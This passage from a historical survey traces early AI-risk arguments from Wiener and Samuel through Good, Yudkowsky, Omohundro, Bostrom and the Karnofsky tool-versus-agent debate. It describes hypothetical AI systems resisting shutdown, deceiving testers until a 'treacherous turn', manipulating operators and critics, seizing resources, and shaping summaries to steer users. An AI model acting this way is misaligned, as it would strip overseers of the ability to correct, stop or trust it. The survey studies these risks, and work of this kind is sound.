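Part of the argument holds even if the slave wants only what the Roman wants and knows much better how to get it. Whenever they disagree about a loan or a lawsuit, the Roman can insist and do worse, or he can give way. If he is sensible, he will give way more and more often, until he is approving decisions he could not have made or even checked. He still owns the slave, and nobody has disobeyed him. Asimov's Machines have roughly this relationship with the officials they advise.

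The philosopher fits neither the tool framing nor the adversary framing well. He helps choose where the ship goes, which Aristotle's rudder does not, and he doesn't revolt as the Helots did. If he is serving himself, he is the Roman's adversary, but the Roman won't discover this by watching for a rebellion. If he is serving the Roman faithfully, he is not an adversary, but the Roman has still lost his independence.

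Wiener worried that the master would depend too much on his slave. Hong recounts that in 1964 the critic Lewis Mumford saw the opposite danger, that rulers no longer depended on anyone who could refuse. Mumford thought the one serious weakness of large centralised systems had always been their dependence on people who resisted and sometimes disobeyed, and that automation had finally removed it. A society could face both dangers at once if its leaders relied on machines for advice and no longer needed its citizens for labour.

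Wiener also uses stories about magic to describe a danger in the connection between people and machines. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official then arrives from the factory where the man's son works, to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener expects disasters of this sort in the real world wherever two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" are coupled to achieve a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. If people also can't interfere once the machine has started, he writes, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

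In this account neither side has to be hostile or defective. The factory owner gives an order in good faith, the machine carries it out, and together they produce a ruinous pile of bottles. A human foreman given the same order would probably have stopped when the warehouse was full, because he would have known untold that the owner wanted to sell the bottles. A foreign agency lacks that shared background. The remedies are for people to communicate more of what they want and keep the ability to interrupt, rather than to punish an owner or defeat a machine. Later researchers built formal models of the problem.

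Wiener makes his point a little less clear by including the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. That is malice rather than misunderstanding. Four years later Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, listed the sorcerer's apprentice beside Frankenstein's monster as examples of one ancient fear. But the apprentice's broom nearly drowns him by following his order to fetch water exactly, while the monster is taking revenge.

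Wiener says that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster, so the danger does not depend on the machine's speed either. His example of a slow process is science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of it, so he can only partly judge whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to notice for the same reason.

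### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints its central passage in abridged form. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

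This is a clear statement of the tool framing from the person who knew the checkers program best. Samuel accepted Wiener's warning about purposes but thought it trivial. He wrote that people who want the house at 70 degrees in the morning should set the thermostat to 70, not 32, and can then sleep without worrying that the furnace controls will prefer some other temperature.

The thermostat is a convenient example because its owner can express everything he wants from it as one number. The owner of the bottle factory wanted to make money from bottles, which he could not express that way, and "maximum productivity" was an imperfect substitute. Samuel was right that a correctly set machine would keep to its setting, but he did not address how hard it is to set one correctly.

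Samuel's claim that nothing comes out except what went in is true in one sense. He wrote the learning procedure, and every later weight followed from it and from the games the program played. But in the 1959 paper that introduced the program, he stressed that he had given it only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors, with the weights left unspecified. If he had been able to write the weights himself, he would have played as well as the machine did. Developers of current AI systems are in the same position, because knowing what went in does not let them foresee what will come out, although Samuel's claim seems to imply that it does.

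Samuel's denial that machines have a will has held up better, since nobody has shown that any machine has one. But the examples of the bottle factory and the war game don't depend on the machine having a will. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes how a machine without one could cause trouble. A system that derives the steps toward its goal may derive some that the programmer never considered and would have forbidden. Instrumental convergence is an argument about which steps those are likely to be.

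Samuel's final dilemma would not have troubled Wiener either, because he had already accepted something close to the second option. Wiener held that people and machines were no different as objects of scientific study, and that purpose was visible in behaviour. The two men were therefore using words such as "intention" in different senses, and they disagreed less than they seemed to about what the checkers program did.

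The historical record gives Samuel some support. Mindell, who studied control systems built between 1916 and 1945, concludes that automatic control brought machines under human intention rather than turning them into autonomous agents. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and almost paranoid. In 1952 Wiener still held that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel made nearly the same argument against him in 1960. But Samuel also observes that Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he wrongly expected computers to stay severely limited. The experience of 1960 to 1981 showed that the computers of that period were manageable, but it could not show that much more capable ones would be.

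Wiener returned to the checkers program in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he compares playing against it to the game between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The Devil is one of God's creatures and seems to owe God everything he can do, which makes it puzzling that the game could be a real one. Samuel's slogan raises the same puzzle about programs. Wiener answers that a creator of limited power can lose to its own creature, and that anyone who plays against a learning machine they built is such a creator. By his definition, which doesn't mention a mind or a will, a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so that its performance improves by some criterion.

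In the book, Wiener also criticizes "gadget worshipers," who admire machines because machines never talk back, and who like to leave dangerous decisions to a device so that they can avoid the blame. Samuel would have agreed that the blame belongs to them. Wiener advised giving people and computers the tasks that suit each, and not expecting a life of leisure with robot slaves.

### Licklider's partnership

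The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider worked out such a division of labour in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which appeared in March 1960, two months before Wiener's article. *What is an internet?* (Nemenyi 2019) describes Wiener's cybernetics as a formative influence on Licklider in the 1940s. Licklider takes his title from the fig tree and a wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp can't feed without the tree. Butler's scholar in *Erewhon* had used clover and bees in much the same way, but to warn that people were already helping machines reproduce.

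Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. In his proposed partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from "humanly extended machines", his term for automated systems in which the remaining people help the machine by doing whatever the engineers had not yet managed to automate.

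The computers of 1960 were poorly suited to this plan. A military commander with ten minutes to decide might need a day with a programmer and a week's wait for an answer, by which time the battle would be over. Licklider therefore complained that people waited too long for computers to respond, whereas Wiener feared machines that people could not keep up with. Licklider proposed that many users share one fast computer and work with it directly. Nemenyi credits Licklider and the network of institutions around him with producing interactive, networked computers by the end of the 1960s, through an office Licklider founded at the Pentagon. Nemenyi also disputes that this work was purely civilian, and shows that Licklider was concerned with computer networks that could survive a nuclear war.

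Symbiosis treats the computer as neither a slave nor a rebel, but it relies on conditions that Wiener had questioned. People must be able to explain their goals to the computer, and they must keep understanding its results in order to judge them. If the computer misinterprets the goals, its routine work will serve the wrong end. The Roman in Wiener's example set the goals and judged the results too, at least officially. Licklider also had little evidence that people spend their time on clerical work, since he had studied only himself.

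He did not expect the partnership to last. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines could do much of the military's thinking on their own by 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He wrote that the fifteen might be ten or 500, but that they should be the most creative and exciting years in the history of human thought. He described in detail what people would do in that period, but not how they would keep any influence once the machines could work without them.

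## Early AI safety writing on danger without malice

In December 1958 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a lecture at IBM, published in 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. The paper is mostly about artificial nerve cells, but near the end Good predicted that people would one day design a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He said an "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and nobody would need to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

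I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good says it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times that amount, but he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He also wrote that the human race might become redundant.

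Aiming to serve people is a different safeguard from docility, because a machine with that aim might refuse a foolish order that a docile machine would carry out. Good's docile machine also has to tell people how to control it, which is odd. Those people would be in the same position as Wiener's Roman if he asked his clever Greek slave for advice on managing slaves.

By 1970 Good was worried about this. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes him explaining why being ready to cut the power isn't enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed and finally imprisoned. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on a machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. Because the first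 steps are only advice that people accept, the machine would already control its own switch by the time anyone saw an attack.

### Rebels, devils and golems

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for AI that benefits people, for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, he asked where an AI's hostile motivation would come from. He thought most people answered this question by imagining a human in the machine's place.

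Yudkowsky argues that rebellion comes naturally only to creatures that evolved as humans did. For millions of years, human ancestors lived in groups where politics largely decided who got food and the best mates, so they evolved emotions such as resentment of low status and the urge to overthrow a chief and take his place. These emotions depend on complicated mental machinery that will not arise in a program by accident. An AI that stops being friendly may act in ways people would call hostile, and may even try to exterminate them, but it will not be acting on a grievance.

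Samuel also denied that machines have a will of their own, and concluded that they were safe. Yudkowsky denies only that an AI would have a grievance, and he still expects danger. His guarantee looks weaker now than in 2001 because he assumed that programmers would design an AI's goals directly. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of resentment and many stories about robot revolts, so a model can produce the speech about dinosaurs whether or not it has a grievance.

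Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in stories about wishes. He pictures the possible interpretations of a wish as points in a space. A compact cluster in the middle fulfils both the spirit and the letter of the wish, while the points around the edge fulfil only the letter. In a "diabolic" misreading, the wish-granter's existing tendencies push it towards the edge. For example, a person who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby. In a "golemic" misreading, named after the clay servants of Jewish legend, the servant doesn't understand what the person meant and picks a poor interpretation more or less at random. Yudkowsky takes his examples of this from a Terry Pratchett novel, in which golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

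Wiener had mentioned both a vengeful genie and wishes that go wrong through poor communication. Yudkowsky separates the two cases, as the devil and the golem. The distinction matters in practice because understanding people better improves a golem but only makes a devil more dangerous.

The retailer's purchasing system, which learned to over-order from a badly designed score, does not quite fit either description. Like a devil, it has a tendency of its own, but it feels no resentment, and explaining the manager's real wishes to it would not necessarily change what it had learned to pursue. Most later writing on AI risk is about such cases. Yudkowsky mentions them in passing, when he credits the better speculations with considering an AI that has an unforeseen tendency unlike any human one.

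### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky argues that Hollywood has trained people to worry about the wrong things, and he calls the result the "adversarial attitude". Even people who don't expect an enemy can have it. Those who picture AIs as slaves worry about how to keep them enslaved, those who picture allies worry about betrayal, and those who picture friends worry about whether the friendship will last. All of them imagine a separate, humanlike will and ask how far they can trust it. They add many safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. In his view, people have already lost once the AI stops wanting to be friendly.

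This criticism applies to more than the adversary framing, because someone who imagines AI as a friend instead of an enemy makes the same mistake.

Yudkowsky's alternative is "unity of will" between people and the AI. When people decide to cross a street, they don't worry that they will interpret the decision as a plan to pave the street over or spend the rest of their lives crossing it, because the mind that forms the wish also carries it out. Yudkowsky wants programmers to work out what in themselves produces a wish and build that into the AI, so that it forms the same wishes instead of merely receiving them as orders. He wants the AI to share the will of an idealised programmer, or better still an idealised altruistic human, so that it can correct its makers' moral mistakes.

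He says that anyone who starts to think about "controlling" the AI should lose their licence to work on it, but he does not reject safeguards. Radiation, for example, might flip a bit in the computer's memory and produce a mind that the AI itself would regard as unfriendly. A friendly AI should therefore want protection against this as much as its programmers do, and should help build the safeguards.

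Unity of will would solve Wiener's problem of people and machines that share a task but not an understanding of it. But programmers would have to know what produces their own wishes and whether they had reproduced it correctly in the AI. A small error might go unnoticed, because the AI could still agree with them about everything they thought to ask. The plan also leaves open how much people would decide afterwards. In Yudkowsky's ideal case, people would trust the AI's moral philosophy more than its programmers', which is roughly how Susan Calvin felt about Asimov's Machines.

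### Conflict over resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a machine with no grievance against people could still come into conflict with them. *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in 2007 and presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, argues that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. By "drives" he means tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In the talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

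Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. One such action is rewriting itself. A better algorithm would permanently improve a chess robot's play, but an accidental change to its goal would do equally lasting harm, so the robot has reason to study itself carefully and state its goal clearly. If its goals include playing both chess and checkers, it needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so the robot can compare them. It will then protect that function. A system that values books would avoid becoming one that burns them, because that would be a disaster by its present standards.

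The robot's reason to avoid shutdown is arithmetic and doesn't depend on fear of death or dislike of people. Suppose the robot expects to play *N* more games if it stays on, and there is a probability *p* that somebody will switch it off first. It can then expect (1 − *p*)*N* games. If it could reduce the probability to *q* by giving up *c* games, doing so would be worthwhile whenever (*p* − *q*)*N* is greater than *c*. With 10,000 games ahead, it would give up as many as 99 of them to remove a one per cent risk of shutdown.

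More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a robot whose only goal is chess has no reason to avoid taking them from others. Omohundro concludes that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument about shutdown, although adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

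In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues adopted this account under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. The more plausible danger, they wrote, is that AIs may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve many different final goals. He lists five: surviving, keeping one's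 final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

Even a modest final goal offers little protection. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and keep checking as long as doing so doesn't require giving up anything it cares about.

Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many goals. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence, and one with equally powerful competitors may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth. Whether a system comes into conflict with people therefore depends partly on its situation, which people overlook if they assume it is an enemy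 by nature.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explains why testing an AI before releasing it might fail as a precaution. The passage is reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in isolation, find that its behaviour keeps improving, and release it.

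Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough and suddenly begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals. An AI with bad aims has as much reason to behave well under test as one with good aims, since that is how it gets released. HAL is one possible precedent in fiction, but lukeprog's timeline lists a closer one, the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

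In probability theory, each good test result multiplies the odds that a system has good aims by the chance of that result given good aims, divided by its chance given bad aims. Suppose that well-meaning systems always pass a test and that ill-meaning ones fail half the time because they are too simple to pretend. Each pass then doubles the odds, and ten independent passes multiply them by about a thousand. If an ill-meaning system can recognise the tests and always passes them, the odds stay the same however many tests it passes.

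Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) objects that if Bostrom is right, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. This is a strong objection to applying Bostrom's argument to every system. But the argument works only for systems that can recognise a test, plan around it and avoid slipping up, and it concerns only behaviour that they can control. Evidence from inside a system, or from earlier versions that lied unconvincingly, could still help show whether it is dangerous.

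The argument nevertheless implies that partial alignment would be hard to detect. In most tests, a system that shared many human aims would behave the same as an enemy biding its time, so a cautious investigator would have to treat it as an enemy.

Bostrom also describes a version without planned deceit, in which an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering questions helpfully, being charming and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere in the sense that nothing else would have served its goal as well. The AI was collaborative but misaligned from the beginning, and it became an opponent only when it had more options.

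### Designing an AI that wants an off switch

Yudkowsky's objection to the adversarial attitude reappears in the *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, a website where he explained many of his later ideas about alignment. The principle states that an AI and its operators should, by design, never come into conflict. If the AI has an off switch, the designers should first think about how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to defend it with armed guards. If they don't trust the AI with the internet, they should try to build one that would do nothing harmful there even if it gained access. They should still keep it disconnected, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they design the core not to melt.

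An AI finds plans by searching for them. If designers let it search for a way out and rely on it finding none, they are assuming they have thought of every route a more capable mind might discover. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

But instrumental convergence makes the rule very difficult to follow. Take an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. If its designers make it value having the button, it will still have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. If they make its goal to have the button pressed whenever people wish, it will try to influence what people wish. If they design it to shut down once somebody presses the button, it may first build a second system to fetch the coffee. They could try to stop it from thinking about the button, but the button is part of the world that it has to understand. Arbital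 calls this a major open problem.

Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he asked only for a method that gave a significant chance of any humans surviving. He still thought the problem could be solved in principle, and imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing simple ideas that worked.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, though not out of hatred. They argue that training produces preferences nobody chose, and that a superintelligence acting on them would use up what people need to live. They think partial alignment would not help much, because an AI that cared slightly about people and more about other things could still leave people with nothing. This last claim depends on the AI being overwhelmingly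 powerful, and it is far less convincing for a system that people can still correct.

The book calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is a striking change, since *Creating Friendly AI* put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment in its list of policies, and the 2010 paper predicted that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce. Yudkowsky still does not portray AI as a rebellious robot. He and Soares propose controls on the people who would build the machine because they think it would be too late to control the machine once it was built.

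### Do these arguments need a coherent agent?

Omohundro's robot pursues one consistent set of preferences, and he argued that advanced systems of almost any design would come to do the same. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and a rival could charge it for every trip. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that competitors already exploit, but Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for all of its own.

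Bostrom disagreed in 2012, arguing that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

The best objection came from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argued in 2018 that the theorem does not restrict what the utility function is about. An observer can describe any behaviour as maximising something, if necessary a function that assigns the highest value to exactly what the system does. Richard Taylor had made a similar complaint when he asked Wiener whether a weighted roulette wheel had a purpose. So a system could be perfectly coherent and never resist shutdown. To predict resistance, one must also assume that its utility function depends on fairly distant results in the outside world.

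Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects that a program's goals have meaning only within the space its designers gave it to search. This makes chess a poor example, since an ordinary chess program searches only board positions and cannot consider being unplugged. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, can reason about being unplugged.

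The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis in a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow found a bias towards keeping the same desires and towards choices that leave more options open, but not towards everything on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader doubt in a debate with Yudkowsky. They agreed at the start that Ngo thought Yudkowsky was wrong in related ways about self-improvement and about consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions by their results.

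The most persuasive reply relies on Arbital's point about searching rather than on the theorem. A thorough search for ways to fetch coffee in the real world will also find ways to prevent shutdown, because shutdown can stop the coffee from arriving. This holds even if the system running the search is inconsistent in every other respect. The commercial incentives that Toner described favour systems that search this way.

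This reply works less well for the planned version of the treacherous turn. That version requires a system to keep the same hidden aim through every test and conversation, perhaps for years, and an inconsistent system would probably give itself away. Researchers have since begun to measure how consistent real models are. The version with the electrodes requires only a goal that matched people's wishes while the AI had few options. But in both versions the AI carries out its own plans. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky suggested building systems that would only report their plans.

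## The debate over tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky came to this question because he helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) one day, which in this debate meant a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It wanted to work out beforehand how to give that machine goals people could live with, but Karnofsky doubted that the machine needed goals at all.

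### A conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his idea by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a transcript along with the six weeks of emails that followed. Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can calculate what would follow from each possible action, its designers can make it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might do harm, because a powerful machine given a hard enough question might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer.

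Karnofsky answered with a sketch of a program a few lines long. The program works out what the user wants and turns that into a scoring rule. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and reports the action with the best score to the user. Karnofsky saw nothing here that would make the program seize hardware or rewrite itself, and he asked Tallinn which part was worrying. Tallinn chose the prediction step. He thought a program that can predict the effects of any action in any field must already be generally intelligent, so Karnofsky had hidden every potential problem in that one line. Karnofsky thought the step could be a plain calculation, modelled on the way people predict things and run on better hardware.

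Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked the system for the best next action and carried it out. It might ask, for example, what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to write, but he didn't think any reasonable person would be tempted to write it. He was more afraid that a greedy or malicious owner would ask the system how to take over the world and follow its instructions.

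Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to what actually happened.

In late June, Tallinn described Karnofsky as more than 99 per cent sure that the first AGI would only report, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, partly because so many things had to be true together.

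### The Google Maps argument

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. One reason was that he expected its approach to fail. Even if a hundred of the best experts had checked a proof that an AGI's goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no trial run.

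His other main reason was that the institute had overlooked tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It compares several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick him, because nothing in it depends on whether he takes its advice.

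| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain that action to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out that action |

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software and choose either version of the second. IBM's Watson, for example, acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He considered this the natural default for AGI too. He also noticed that Omohundro, in his paper on AI drives, defined an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and so assumed the point Karnofsky was disputing.

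Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that an AGI would have to emerge by rewriting its own code and would become an agent on the way. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to act to gather data, but he said it could ask for more data and explain why. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, and that the remedy was security against such people.

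### One request, two procedures

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested the distinction in *Tools versus agents* by imagining that both kinds of system were asked to "prevent human suffering". Killing everyone would satisfy the request, and so would curing all diseases and making people young and immortal. An agent that ranked the first plan higher would carry it out. A tool would show its user both plans, and the user would choose the second.

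The tool seems much safer, but its list of plans would probably be very long. It might begin with thousands of ways to kill or lobotomise people, and the good plans might not appear at all. Armstrong says even such a list would be useful, because the programmers would learn that the system had misunderstood them and could correct it.

The summaries are a bigger problem. A plan that would kill all humans would appear only as a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and running a certain piece of code, and the user would have to rely on the system to explain where they led. The programmers therefore need a rule for what counts as a good summary. If the rule were that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewired their minds to make them agree would satisfy it. Armstrong concludes that writing a rule that works is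 nearly as hard as writing safe goals for an agent.

The way a tool AI scores plans can also make it dangerous. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could follow it to the end, but people would stop after a death or two, so a tool that took this into account would give the plan a low score. It would give high scores to plans that people would find attractive or could not stop once started.

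Readers who discussed Armstrong's post saw that the risk of manipulation depends on what the tool scores. It could score each plan by what would happen *if somebody carried it out*, or by what would happen *if the tool displayed it*. Under the first method, which Karnofsky's sketch uses, seductive wording doesn't raise a plan's score, because the score already assumes that somebody will follow the plan. But the tool would also recommend plans that people would abandon halfway. Designers who want advice that works on real people therefore have a reason to use the second method, under which manipulation can raise the score.

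### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky made four points in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, published a few weeks later. The first was that a tool would need much the same safety research as an agent, because both must model the world and find the user within that model. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in selling oranges could not help a company sell bananas.

His second point was that "just show me the plan" sounds safe only because it is in English. A programmer has to turn it into something like "increase the match between the user's beliefs and reality", which is an instruction to change somebody's mind. The program also could not check every possible action, as it does in Karnofsky's sketch. Even for a Rubik's Cube, mathematicians took decades to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they needed new mathematics and new programs. A system that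 planned better than people would have to do similar original research, so its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what its user wanted.

The user might also be unable to check the answer. If somebody asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a system predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust the prediction. Requiring plans that people understand creates another problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system only gives a report, but it selects the report for its effect on the patient. The report states with near certainty that the patient will soon die of the disease. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease and costs nothing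 in treatment.

Thirdly, Yudkowsky denied that tool AI was obvious enough to make ignoring it negligent, since I. J. Good, Asimov and the leading AI textbook had not proposed it either. He also disputed that most software gives advice. A car applies stability control without its driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that leave decisions to them and forget the rest. Lastly, he argued that deciding between such designs takes full-time specialists.

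Karnofsky responded in the comments that only the second point concerned whether tools were safe. The first and last were about whether the institute deserved donations even if tools were the better approach, and the third depended on how strong the case for tools was. On the second point, he thought he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement. They did narrow the disagreement a little. Yudkowsky said a powerful learning system might represent the world in terms no person could recognise, so nobody could tell what its predictions referred to. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't process information the way he does either, yet its makers had built a display he could use. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms and was already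 much harder to explain than a map.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky on this question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had once guessed that experts ignored AI risk for good reasons and that the tool–agent distinction was probably one of them. After meeting more AI researchers, he found that most had not considered the risk. He gave his technical reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. It was also extremely hard to see how the new neural networks reached their answers. He did not give up on tools, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

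### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the pair with four types, which are summarised in Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts by itself to pursue goals that may be very long-term. A tool, unlike the others, is not built to pursue goals.

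Bostrom expected oracles, genies and sovereigns to have much the same abilities in the end, because someone could ask an oracle what a sovereign would do and then do it, or order a genie only to answer questions. He did not think an oracle was clearly the safest. Even one that worked perfectly would give enormous power to its owner, as Karnofsky had feared.

A genie could also describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. But Grace points out that the future is too complicated to describe in full, so the genie has to choose which details to mention. If it is wrong about what people value and doesn't know it, it won't mention the detail that would have made them refuse. For example, the retailer's purchasing system could show its manager every order in advance and never mention that the money would run out in March.

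Grace sorts the types by how goal-directed a system is and how much say people keep in what it does. A system could lack goals and still leave people little say. Her example is a program that endlessly reads scientific papers and turns them into good popular books, without trying to bring anything about. Karnofsky had treated having no goals and leaving decisions to people as a single property.

Bostrom's main argument against tools was that they too have to search for solutions, and may find one that nobody intended. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, though the program had no plan or intention to cheat. Bostrom predicted that more powerful searches would produce more dangerous surprises, and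 that a sophisticated search might begin to make plans, such as acquiring more computing power. *Superintelligence 16*, notes from the same reading group, restates his point as the claim that a strong enough search process is "more or less a goal". But one participant, who had run general-purpose problem solvers, felt pretty sure that no agent would emerge inside them.

### Why users might prefer agents

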